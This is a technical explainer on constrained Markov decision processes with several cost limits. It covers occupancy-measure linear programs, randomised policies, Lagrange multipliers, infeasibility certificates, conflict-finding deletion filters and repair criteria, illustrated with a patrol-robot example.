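# Many simultaneous constraints and conflicting rules in constrained Markov decision processes

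## Constrained Markov decision processes with several cost limits

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions to earn reward and must keep one or more expected costs within fixed limits. It adds these limits to the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the usual source for the framework. Altman had in mind engineering problems, such as a network controller that must limit delay and data loss while keeping throughput high. The range of uses has since widened. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, mentions robots that must avoid physical hazards, vehicles that must respect safety rules, and language models that must meet requirements on toxicity and honesty.

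Such systems rarely have only one limit. An agent may be able to meet each limit on its own but not all of them at once. Even when some policy meets them all, training may fail to find it.

### States, costs and budgets

A Markov decision process has a set of states and a set of actions. At each step the agent is in some state s, picks an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The process then moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. The agent's policy π(a | s) is the probability that it picks a in state s. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state, while a randomised one chooses at random between actions in at least one state.

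Rewards arrive over an unlimited number of steps, so the usual objective discounts them. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the expected discounted reward of a policy is

R(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where the first state s₀ comes from a fixed start distribution β. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

A CMDP adds m cost functions, c₁ to cₘ. Each has an expected discounted total Cᵢ(π), which the same formula gives with cᵢ in place of r, and each has its own budget dᵢ. The problem is then to

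maximise R(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i from 1 to m.

A policy that meets all m conditions is feasible. Some authors, such as Tercan and Ozay (2025) in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, write the conditions as minimums, so that each total must reach a threshold. The two forms are equivalent, since spending at least 30% of the time inside a zone means spending at most 70% outside it. Others, including Agnihotri, also use the long-run average per step in place of the discounted total, which suits a machine that runs without a natural end.

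The start distribution matters more in a CMDP than in an ordinary Markov decision process, where one policy can be optimal from every start. As Tercan and Ozay stress, the best CMDP policy for one start distribution may not be the best for another, because each budget covers an average over starts. Suppose a delivery robot begins half its runs in an empty yard and half on a busy road. It faces almost no risk in the yard, so it can take nearly twice the budgeted risk on the road. If every run began on the road, the same policy would take nearly twice the budgeted risk on average.

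### Limits on averages and rules for every state

A CMDP budget limits the expected cost, so individual runs may exceed it. Suppose the budget is one expected step per run in a dangerous area, without discounting. One robot spends exactly one step there in every run, while another spends 100 steps there in one run out of every 100 and stays away in the rest. Their expected costs are equal, but few people would call them equally safe. A rule such as "never enter the area" is a different kind of requirement because it must hold with probability 1 in every state the agent reaches.

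Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish seven constraint formulations. Some limit an expected total cost, one limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and the strictest require a cost limit to hold with certainty, either on the running total or at each step. Stricter formulations usually give more safety but less reward. Most research has nevertheless used limits on expectations, and McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, notes that many of the other settings have long-standing open problems.

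A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps also limits the probability of any unsafe step. If N is the number of unsafe steps in a run, the probability that N is at least 1 is at most the expected value of N, so a limit of 0.01 expected unsafe steps guarantees at most a 1% chance of any unsafe step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this bound to define a cost function for robots. Over a run of T + 1 steps, each unsafe step has cost 1 − δ/(T + 1) and each safe step has cost −δ/(T + 1), so the total cost is N − δ. Keeping the expected total at or below zero therefore keeps the chance of any unsafe step at or below δ. Discounting weakens this guarantee by an amount of order δT(1 − γ). A low probability of any unsafe step does not guarantee a low expected number of them. A robot that spends a hundred steps in the dangerous area in one run out of a hundred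 has a 1% chance of entering it, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 1, a hundred times the limit of 0.01.

A CMDP can express a strict rule in one extreme case, where every forbidden action has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0. Because costs are never negative, their expected total can be zero only if the agent never takes a forbidden action.

### Why designers keep the costs separate

The obvious alternative to a CMDP is to subtract the costs from the reward, each with a fixed weight, and train on the result. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against this wherever a requirement is non-negotiable. A weight sets the trade-off between reward and cost but not the resulting level of cost, so a designer who needs a particular level has to find the weight by trial and error, training and measuring each time. In one experiment that they replicated, at least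 half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and finding a suitable weight took seven full training runs. With several costs, the designer must choose the weights jointly, because changing one alters the effect of the others. A grid of seven values per weight would require 49 runs for two costs and 16,807 for five.

Weights also transfer badly from one task to another. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) trained six simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque below 25%. A fixed weight of 0.1 on torque brought four of the robots under the limit and left the other two at 28.5% and 32.8%. One of the four, a running robot called HalfCheetah, met the limit by failing at its task, and its reward fell from 2,989.5 with no penalty to −0.4. A version that adjusted the weight during training earned 1,547.1 on the same robot at 26.7%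 torque, slightly over the limit.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that separate budgets help with accountability. A trained robot either meets the requirement "torque below 25%" or doesn't, and raising the figure to 30% visibly changes the task. Halving a weight in a weighted sum can have the same effect but pass for routine tuning. When requirements conflict and one has to give way, separate budgets at least leave a record of which one did. For soft preferences, where no particular level is required, they accept that a weighted sum may be better.

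### Occupancy measures and the linear program

Keeping m budgets separate is of little use unless we can solve the resulting problem. One apparent difficulty is that the expected reward is not a linear function of the policy. For example, suppose a robot in a corridor earns a reward of 1, with no discounting, if it chooses "forward" at two places in a row. Always going forward earns 1 and never doing so earns 0. Tossing a fair coin at each place earns 1/4 on average, whereas a linear function would give 1/2.

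A change of variables removes the difficulty. The occupancy measure ρ(s, a) of a policy is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in state s taking action a:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Every expected total is now a weighted sum of these shares:

R(π) = [ Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) ] / (1 − γ)

The same holds for each Cᵢ with cᵢ in place of r, so the reward and all m costs are linear in ρ.

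Not every table of shares is possible, because the agent cannot spend time in a state without first getting there. For each state s′ the shares have to satisfy a balance equation,

Σₐ ρ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) β(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a)

where the last sum runs over all states and actions. On the left is the time spent in s′. On the right are the runs that start there and the arrivals from elsewhere. These equations are linear as well. Together with the condition that no share is negative, they confine ρ to what *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as a convex polytope, a flat-sided body that generalises the polygon to many dimensions. Each budget cuts this body along a flat plane and discards one side.

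A finite CMDP is therefore a linear program, which means maximising a linear function over a flat-sided region. Fast and reliable solvers exist for such problems. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the program has 10,000 unknowns and 1,000 balance equations. Going from two budgets to two hundred adds 198 inequalities, so a large number of limits adds little computation when the process is small and fully known.

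To read the policy off a solution, divide each share by the total for its state:

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σₐ′ ρ(s, a′)

In states that the agent never visits, any choice will do. In the corridor, averaging the occupancy measures of "always forward" and "never forward" differs from tossing a coin at every place. At the first place the two policies have equal shares, so the robot goes forward with probability 1/2. Only "always forward" reaches the second place, so there the robot goes forward for certain, and its expected reward is 1/2, as it should be. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) proves the general result, including for continuous state spaces, that any average of discounted occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of some stationary randomised policy (one that uses the same action probabilities each time it is in a given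 state).

The linear program requires a list of all states and the exact transition probabilities. A robot that learns from camera images has neither, so learning systems mostly use the Lagrangian for CMDPs.

### The patrol example

A small example shows most of what can happen with several limits. At each step, a patrol robot picks one of three zones. It earns a reward of 1 in zone 0 and nothing elsewhere, but it must spend minimum shares of its time in zones 1 and 2. The example simplifies a monitoring problem from *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), in which the agent had to spend a third of its time in each of two regions and could not move freely between the three. The robot here can move freely, so the only difficulty is dividing its time among the zones.

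This is a CMDP with one state and three actions. Write p0, p1 and p2 for the shares of time in the three zones. The balance equation shrinks to p0 + p1 + p2 = 1, and the reward, as an average per step, is p0. With minimums of 0.3 the linear program is to

maximise p0 subject to p1 ≥ 0.3, p2 ≥ 0.3 and p0 + p1 + p2 = 1

with no share negative. Any time in zones 1 and 2 beyond the minimum is time lost to zone 0, so the best policy spends exactly 0.3 in each of them. The solution is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), with a reward of 0.4.

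### Why the best policy may have to randomise

The robot in this solution picks its zone at random, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. It must randomize because a deterministic policy in a one-state process always chooses the same zone, and each of the three such policies violates at least one of the minimums.

Geometry explains why randomising is common in CMDPs and unnecessary without constraints. The possible shares form a triangle whose corners, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), are the three deterministic policies. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) states more generally that, for processes with a finite number of steps, the corners of the occupancy polytope are deterministic policies. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at some corner, so an unconstrained problem always has a deterministic solution. Budgets cut off the old corners and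 create new ones. In the patrol example, they leave a smaller triangle with corners (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), (0, 0.7, 0.3) and (0, 0.3, 0.7), all of which require randomising.

The number of constraints limits how much randomising an optimal policy needs. According to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, a feasible problem with M constraints has an optimal stationary policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one, in total across all states. The patrol robot reaches this bound, with three actions where a deterministic policy has one. Constraints that do not bind need not add any randomising. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) gives a tighter limit for a problem with long-run averages, where a mixture of at most r + 1 deterministic policies is enough if the binding constraints span r independent directions. The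 agent can draw one of these policies at random at the start and keep to it.

With that last construction, a patrol robot could draw one zone at the start, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and stay there for good. Its expected shares of time would be exactly right, but it would leave two zones unguarded in every run. A robot that draws a new zone at each step has the same expected shares and comes close to them in any long run. The two robots are equally good under the CMDP because its budgets limit only expectations. A designer who cares about the difference has to add another constraint to capture it.

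### Multipliers as prices, and room to spare

The Lagrangian moves the constraints into the objective. Each budget gets a Lagrange multiplier λᵢ, a number that is zero or more, and the new objective is

L(π, λ) = R(π) − Σ λᵢ (Cᵢ(π) − dᵢ)

For fixed multipliers, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process with reward r − Σ λᵢcᵢ, which standard learning methods can handle. Training then has to find the multipliers. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues rely on the fact that a CMDP has no duality gap. This means that if we take the highest value of L that any policy can reach for each λ, the lowest of these values over all λ equals the best reward in the original problem.

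In the patrol example, L is p0 + λ1(p1 − 0.3) + λ2(p2 − 0.3). For given multipliers, its highest value is max(1, λ1, λ2) − 0.3λ1 − 0.3λ2. This is lowest at λ1 = λ2 = 1, where it equals 0.4, the reward found before.

The optimal multiplier λᵢ measures how much the best reward rises per unit when constraint i is loosened slightly. If the minimum for zone 1 drops from 0.3 to 0.2, the robot moves 0.1 of its time to zone 0 and the reward rises by 0.1, so the multiplier is 1. A constraint with slack has a multiplier of zero. Tercan and Ozay show that loosening each threshold by δᵢ can raise the best reward by at most Σ λᵢδᵢ, even for larger changes, and that the solution to the same program also gives an upper bound on the best reward from any other start distribution.

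Correct weights do not by themselves determine the correct policy. At λ1 = λ2 = 1, every zone is worth 1 per step, so all policies tie, including one that never leaves zone 0. Raising λ1 to 1.01 makes it optimal to spend all the time in zone 1, and lowering both weights to 0.99 makes it optimal to spend all of it in zone 0. No fixed pair of weights makes the correct split of time, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the only optimum. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues built their paper on this observation. It adds to the case against fixed weights because a designer could find exactly the right ones here and still get the wrong policy.

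Much of the theory also assumes strict feasibility, or Slater's condition, which means that some policy meets every constraint with room to spare. With minimums of 0.3, the policy (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) clears both by 0.1. The optimal multipliers can add up to no more than the difference between the optimal reward and such a policy's reward, divided by the policy's smallest margin. Here that bound is (0.4 − 0.2) / 0.1 = 2, which equals the sum of the two multipliers of 1.

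If both minimums are raised to 0.5, the only feasible policy is (0, 0.5, 0.5), which meets both exactly. Without any slack, the optimal multipliers have no upper bound: λ1 = λ2 = 1 and λ1 = λ2 = 1,000 are both optimal. A "never" rule written as a budget of zero has the same problem, since no policy can have a cost below zero. It is usually simpler to delete the forbidden actions from the model.

If the minimums are p1 ≥ 0.6 and p2 ≥ 0.6, the robot cannot meet both, because it would need 1.2 times the available time. It can meet the minimum for zone 1 alone, with (0.4, 0.6, 0), or for zone 2 alone, with (0.4, 0, 0.6). This is about the smallest example of rules that are each reasonable but impossible to satisfy together, which makes it a convenient test for any method proposed for resolving such conflicts.

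## When constraints cannot all hold together

In the patrol example, the minimums of 0.6 for zones 1 and 2 obviously clash, but nobody can spot such a clash by reading the rules when there are hundreds of states and a dozen budgets. A clash can be defined precisely using occupancy measures. Each budget limits the measures to a half-space, the region on one side of a plane. Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, write C for the set of points that satisfy every constraint and D for the set of occupancy measures that some policy can produce. If C and D have no point in common, no policy meets all the constraints. This joint infeasibility can arise even when D overlaps each half-space separately.

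### Rules, environments and starting states

C depends on the rules and D on the agent and its environment, so the conflict can come from either. With the 0.6 minimums, it comes from the rules, because shares of time add up to 1 in every environment. A faster robot or a better map would not make the minimums compatible.

Other sets of rules conflict only because of the environment. Grontas and colleagues simulated an agent crossing between opposite corners of a 25-by-25 grid with 45 obstacle cells. Each move has a 5% chance of taking the agent to a random neighbouring cell. One constraint limits the discounted share of time away from the destination to 0.9, which allows a trip of up to 229 steps at γ = 0.99. Another limits the discounted share of time in obstacle cells. A feasible policy existed when this second limit was 0.001 or 0.0002, and the agent took a longer route under the stricter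 limit. No policy was feasible at 0.00002. The random moves cause this conflict, because without them any obstacle-free route of up to 229 steps would satisfy both constraints.

Whether the constraints can be met also depends on the starting state. A car that is one metre from a wall and travelling fast will hit it whatever the driver does. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) calls a state feasible if some policy keeps the constraint at every later step. The agent should maximise reward within the constraint if its state is feasible, and minimise future violations if it is not. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) adopts much the same rule for robots, which should take the best safe action, or the least unsafe one if no action is safe.

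A policy can meet a budget on average even when some starting states are infeasible on their own. For example, the delivery robot may be able to meet its risk budget overall, even if no policy could meet it from the busy road alone. Tercan and Ozay prove that the start distributions with at least one feasible policy form a convex set, so any blend of two feasible distributions is also feasible. However, a feasible blend can include an infeasible distribution, as in the robot example.

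### Restricted policies

A designer can also create a conflict by restricting which policies are allowed. With minimums of only 0.3, the patrol robot has many feasible policies, but none is deterministic. There are still good reasons to avoid randomized policies. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

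Requiring a deterministic policy makes the computation much harder. The linear program no longer applies, because the average of two deterministic policies is usually a randomised one. Feinberg proved that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, as *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (2023) recounts. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. McMahan notes that with two or more constraints, even finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard.

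A construction in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that deciding whether a deterministic policy can meet two budgets at once can be NP-hard. The agent goes through a list of whole numbers, say 5, 5 and 4, and adds each number to one of two running costs. Each cost has a budget of half the total, here 7. To meet both budgets, a deterministic policy must split the list into two parts with equal sums, and deciding whether such a split exists is an NP-hard problem called Partition. The list 5, 5, 4 has no such split, so the two budgets conflict, although the agent could meet either one alone by adding every number to the other cost. Randomising would not help under the paper's own constraints, which must hold in every run. If the budgets cover only expected costs, the agent can meet both by tossing a fair coin at each step, which makes each expected cost 7.

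McMahan gives a polynomial-time method for computing a nearly optimal deterministic policy under a single constraint on expected cost. The method does not extend to two constraints, for which even approximation is provably intractable.

Whether constraints are compatible can depend on memory as well as randomness. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, require the expected future cost to stay within a limit after every possible history, not just at the start. In their example, the process begins in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability and then moves to s₃, where a risky action brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The limit on future cost is 0 at s₁ and 1 at the other two states. A memoryless policy must act the same way at s₃ whichever state came first, so it can never take the risky action and earns nothing. A policy with memory can take the action only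 after s₂ and earn an expected reward of γ/2. If the expected reward also had to be at least γ/4, a policy with memory could meet all the requirements, but no memoryless policy could. Gan and Mandal also give a polynomial-time algorithm for computing a nearly optimal policy with memory and prove that the memoryless version of the problem is NP-hard.

Using too small a neural network unintentionally restricts the policy. Suppose the patrol robot must spend 90% of the day in zone 1 and 90% of the night in zone 2. A policy that depends on the time of day can easily satisfy both constraints. If the network is too small to distinguish day from night, the robot chooses each zone with the same probability at all times. Both zones would then need a probability of 0.9, which is impossible because the total would be 1.8.

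### Bad training and bad estimates

Training may fail to find a feasible policy even when one exists and the network can represent it. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes infeasibility to two causes, badly designed constraints and imperfectly trained policies. In its emergency braking example, a policy trained for 50 steps drives into situations where it can no longer satisfy the constraint, and training for 10,000 steps largely removes the problem.

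More training does not always stop a learner from violating a limit, even when the limit can be met. Lee and colleagues describe a process with one real decision, left or right, and a limit of 0.85 on the probability of failure. Going right fails with probability of about 0.59, and going left whenever possible fails with probability 0.89. Going left once and right from then on fails with probability 0.82. A simple learner whose current policy is to go right uses this last figure to judge going left, so it considers left safe and switches to it because it is faster. It then finds that the risk is 0.89 and switches back, and the cycle repeats forever. Someone who saw only the repeated violations might wrongly conclude that the limit could not be met.

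Estimation errors can produce false conflicts in the same way. Suppose both patrol minimums are 0.5, so that (0, 0.5, 0.5) is the only feasible policy, and the robot's sensors miss 2% of its time in zone 1. To record a share of 0.5 there, the robot must spend about 0.51 of its time in the zone. That leaves less than 0.5 for the other zone, so the problem looks infeasible. With minimums of 0.3, the problem would still look feasible despite the same error, which is one practical reason to want strict feasibility.

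Learning algorithms deal with this by moving the limits. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) replaces the cost limit b with b + τ when small violations are allowed and with b − Δ when none are. The looser limit can add as much as Kτ of violation over K episodes. The tighter limit protects the true one, but it can be met only if some policy keeps its cost at least Δ below b, so tightening the limit to allow for uncertainty in the data can create a conflict.

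The limits may also be unknown. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) estimates required minimums from data and raises them by a safety margin, but evaluates policies optimistically. If some policy truly meets the raised minimums, the estimated problem has a solution in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. In imitation learning, where an agent learns by copying an expert, *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) suggests that learning the constraints may make a conflict more likely. I expect the same wherever people infer rules separately from noisy examples, because the inferred rules may not be compatible.

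### Proving that no policy exists

For a small process with known transition probabilities, one linear program determines whether any policy satisfies all the constraints. A solver looks for any occupancy measure that satisfies the balance equations and the budgets, ignoring the reward. Any measure it finds gives a feasible policy. If none exists, the solver can return a short proof of infeasibility, called a Farkas certificate.

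The certificate is a set of non-negative weights, one for each constraint. In the patrol example with minimums of 0.6, the weights (1, 1) are enough. Adding the two constraints with these weights gives p1 + p2 ≥ 1.2, but the most any policy can achieve is 1. Anyone can check this without trusting the solver or knowing how it works. Farkas' lemma guarantees that a linear system has such a certificate exactly when it is infeasible. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) uses the lemma to build these proofs.

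With many states, the most that a policy can achieve is less obvious, so the certificate has to include a proof of that too. Write the constraints as minimums, Cᵢ(π) ≥ τᵢ, with weights zᵢ. The certificate then also lists a number V(s) for each state, such that

V(s) ≥ Σ zᵢ cᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a

Σ β(s) V(s) < Σ zᵢ τᵢ

The first condition ensures that no policy can collect a weighted total above V(s) from state s. The second ensures that even this upper bound, averaged over the start distribution, is below the weighted demand. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, a checker only has to test 10,001 inequalities, without solving for anything. Any positive multiple of a certificate is also a certificate. This is related to why Lagrange multipliers can grow without limit when constraints conflict during training.

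Such proofs are useful because solvers and verification tools contain bugs. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extends them to requirements on long-run behaviour. For example, a server may have to answer every request with probability above 0.9 and fail with probability below 0.01.

Grontas and colleagues detect infeasibility without a general-purpose solver. Their algorithm alternates between finding a point in D, which satisfies the dynamics, and a point in C, which satisfies the constraints. If D and C do not meet, the gap between the two points converges to the shortest shift that would make the sets touch. For the patrol robot, this shift lowers both minimums by 0.1, in the same proportions as the certificate (1, 1). The gap can stall for a while at a wrong value, so the algorithm instead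 reports infeasibility when its occupancy measure has almost stopped changing and still violates a constraint.

The method needs only simple repeated steps, and it scales well. On random CMDPs with 5,000 states, 10 actions, 10 constraints and dense transitions, it took an average of 10.6 seconds, compared with 757 seconds for the commercial solver Gurobi, though its solutions had a slightly worse objective value. Gurobi was faster on sparse problems with 100 states.

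### Why checking pairs is not enough

Checking rules two at a time can miss a conflict. Suppose the patrol robot must spend at least 40% of its time in each of three zones. Any two of these rules can be met together, since they need 80% of its time, but all three would need 120%. The same can happen with larger groups of rules. If there are ten zones with a minimum of 11% each, any nine rules need only 99% of the robot's time, so the conflict appears only when all ten are checked together.

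*On the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem, IISs and IIS-hypergraphs* (Amaldi, Pfetsch and Trotter, 2002) restates a classical result that a minimal conflict among linear inequalities in n variables involves at most n + 1 of them. The three-zone robot has two free variables, because the third share follows from the other two, so its minimal conflicts can involve up to three rules. In a CMDP with thousands of state-action pairs, the bound is too high to help much. Testing every subset of 20 budgets would take about a million linear programs. A single program can test whether all 20 can be met together, but it doesn't provide a short list of budgets to reconsider.

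### Finding a smallest conflicting group

An irreducible infeasible subset (IIS) is a set of constraints that cannot all hold together, but removing any one of them makes the rest satisfiable. The same problem may have another IIS with fewer constraints.

The standard way to find a minimal infeasible set of constraints is the deletion filter, which Dravnieks introduced in 1989 and developed with Chinneck in *Locating Minimal Infeasible Constraint Sets in Linear Programs* (1991). Chinneck's *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization* (2007) sets out the procedure. The filter removes each constraint in turn and tests those that remain. If they are feasible, the removed constraint is needed for the conflict and is put back. If they are still infeasible, the removed constraint stays out.

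Suppose the patrol robot has four rules: p1 ≥ 0.6, p0 ≥ 0.1, p2 ≥ 0.6 and p0 ≤ 0.5.

- Without p1 ≥ 0.6 the others are feasible, so it goes back.
- Without p0 ≥ 0.1 the others still conflict, so it goes for good.
- Without p2 ≥ 0.6 the remaining two are feasible, so it goes back.
- Without p0 ≤ 0.5 the remaining two still conflict, so it goes for good.

That leaves the two minimums of 0.6. The filter solves one linear program per constraint, but each differs little from the one before, and Chinneck reports that the whole search usually takes a small fraction of the time needed to discover the infeasibility. In a CMDP, the filter should keep the balance equations, because a designer can't change the dynamics. Some solvers let users mark constraints that the filter must never remove.

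The filter returns only one IIS even if there are several, and the order of testing determines which. If the robot must also spend half its time in zone 0, every pair of the three minimums conflicts. Testing zone 0 first removes its rule, and the filter reports a conflict between zones 1 and 2. If zone 1 is tested first, the filter reports a conflict between zones 0 and 2. The output therefore doesn't show the designer which rule is wrong. The sensible routine is to repair the reported conflict and test again until the problem is feasible.

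Current software routinely offers these tools. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) includes a deletion filter and an additive method, which starts from an empty set and adds constraints until a conflict appears. It also has a faster mode whose output may contain unnecessary constraints. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) draws on the same methods to explain optimisation results to users. None of these methods is guaranteed to find the IIS with the fewest constraints, and Amaldi and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an IIS within any constant factor of the minimum size.

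### Three meanings of the smallest repair

Knowing which rules conflict does not determine how to change them. In the 0.6 and 0.6 case, three reasonable definitions of the smallest change lead to different patrols.

One option is to minimise the total shortfall. Each rule gets a non-negative slack variable, so that p1 + e1 ≥ 0.6 and p2 + e2 ≥ 0.6, and we minimise e1 + e2. Chinneck calls such constraints elastic. The minimum is 0.2, and any division of the time from (0, 0.6, 0.4) to (0, 0.4, 0.6) achieves it. Reward doesn't distinguish between these policies, because none of them spends any time in zone 0.

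Minimising the largest shortfall removes the ambiguity. The robot's policy is then (0, 0.5, 0.5), which falls short of each rule by 0.1. This is fair in that the shortfalls are equal, but it breaks both rules when breaking one would have been enough.

If the aim is instead to break as few rules as possible, the robot can keep the rule for zone 1 and break the one for zone 2. The count of broken rules ignores how badly each is broken, so once the robot is breaking the zone 2 rule, it may as well collect some reward. The best policy becomes (0.4, 0.6, 0), which never visits zone 2. This may be the right approach for a rule that is worthless unless fully met, such as a minimum dose of a drug, but it probably isn't for a patrol.

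The first two criteria also depend on units. If a shortfall in zone 2 counts double, minimizing the total puts the whole shortfall in zone 1, at (0, 0.4, 0.6), and minimizing the maximum gives about (0, 0.47, 0.53). Shares of time have a fairly clear natural scale, but there is no comparable scale for deciding how many collisions equal an hour's delay. Somebody has to choose the weights, and a designer can do so openly by assigning a penalty to each relaxation.

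Grontas and colleagues use another measure, the straight-line distance between occupancy measures, which also gives (0, 0.5, 0.5) here. In their infeasible grid worlds, with a limit of 0.9 on time away from the destination, the agent following the nearest policy concentrated on avoiding obstacles and headed for the destination only if it happened to end up nearby. When they tightened that limit to 0.6, the agent appeared to choose at random between a route that was too dangerous and wandering in a safe part of the grid. A compromise between two rules in the space of occupancy measures can be a policy that randomly breaks one rule or the other.

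The criteria also differ in how hard they are to compute. Minimizing the total shortfall takes a linear program with one extra variable per constraint, and minimizing the largest shortfall takes only one extra variable in all, so both are about as easy as the original problem. Minimizing the number of broken constraints is NP-hard. Chinneck credits the proofs to Sankaran (1993), Chakravarti (1994) and Amaldi and Kann (1995). These results concern linear inequalities in general, but a CMDP with a single state can impose arbitrary linear constraints on how often each action is chosen, so the problem is also NP-hard for CMDPs in general.

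With ten budgets, a computer can try all 1,024 subsets, so the hardness matters little. With hundreds, people use approximations. One is to solve the elastic problem and drop every constraint that the solution violates, which always restores feasibility but can remove many more constraints than necessary. Chinneck lists 212 violated constraints for a test model called cplex1, where removing one would have been enough. A better heuristic removes constraints one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal reduces the total shortfall most.

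### Judging a policy that misses its limits

When some violation is unavoidable, comparing policies by reward alone is misleading because a policy can get more reward by violating the constraints further. Tercan and Ozay correct for this with a two-part measure of regret. The first part, δ, is the amount by which the policy falls short on each constraint. The second, ε, is the gap between its reward and the best reward available to a policy allowed the same shortfalls.

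With patrol minimums of 0.3, the policy (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) earns 0.5, more than the feasible optimum of 0.4, but falls 0.1 short in zone 1. The best policy allowed that shortfall also earns 0.5, so ε is 0 and the gain over the feasible optimum comes entirely from the violation.

The measure identifies waste but does not resolve conflicts between rules. In the 0.6 and 0.6 case, (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.6, 0) both have ε = 0. Their shortfalls are (0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0.6), so neither has the smaller shortfall on both rules. By contrast, (0, 0.9, 0.1) has ε = 0.3 because it spends time in zone 1 that no rule requires.

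Tercan and Ozay developed the measure to study what happens when the start distribution changes after training, and they concentrate on cases with no shortfall. For a fixed policy, feasibility is easy to recheck: each expected total is a weighted average over starting states, so each constraint cuts the set of start distributions with a flat plane. The best achievable reward is harder, since it normally means solving the CMDP again. Their cheapest bound reuses the old solution of the dual linear program, in which the start distribution affects the objective but not the constraints. If W(s) and λᵢ are that solution, then for a new start distribution β₁ and allowed shortfalls δᵢ the best reward is at most

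Σ β₁(s) W(s) − Σ λᵢ (τᵢ − δᵢ)

The bound is finite even if no policy is feasible from β₁, so it cannot test for joint infeasibility. It is tight where feasible policies exist. On 100 random CMDPs with 100 states and two constraints, its median error was below 0.3% of the true value even for the most distant start distributions. A bound from the general theory of perturbed linear programs was off by up to 9%, and one based on concavity by up to 61%.

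They also tried a pendulum that has to balance upright above water, with one limit on time under water and another on energy. They trained policies on three start distributions and tested each policy on 100 other random ones. A policy passed a test if it met both limits and came within 0.01 of the best reward. The policy trained on uniform starts passed 51 tests, the one trained near the top passed 33, and the one trained at the bottom passed one. The policy trained at the bottom met the limits for a fairly wide range of starts, but it used so little torque that it lost reward. A pendulum that starts upright needs hardly any torque, so the policy trained near the top could use a lot in other positions, which it rarely reached, without exceeding its average energy limit, but it exceeded that limit from most other starts.

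## Training with one Lagrange multiplier per constraint

A system that learns from experience cannot use the linear programs and certificates of the last section. It usually searches for the policy and the multipliers together through primal-dual training, which keeps one multiplier per constraint and adjusts it as cost measurements come in. Each new constraint adds only one number to track, but in practice the multipliers can oscillate when the constraints are compatible, and they grow without bound when the constraints conflict.

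### One round of training

Each round has two steps. With the multipliers fixed, the learner improves its policy on the priced reward r − Σ λᵢcᵢ. It then measures the expected costs of the new policy and changes each multiplier:

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η (Cᵢ(π) − dᵢ))

Here η is the step size. If η is 0.1 and a cost is 2 over its budget, its multiplier rises by 0.2. If the cost is 2 under budget, the multiplier falls by 0.2, but never below zero, because a negative multiplier would reward the agent for increasing the cost. For a requirement written as a minimum, the multiplier rises when the total is below that minimum.

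*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) analyses dual descent, in which the learner finds a nearly optimal policy for the current multipliers before changing them. Finding such a policy for every update takes a lot of computation, so most systems take a small policy step and then a smaller multiplier step. The multipliers have to change slowly enough for the policy to adapt.

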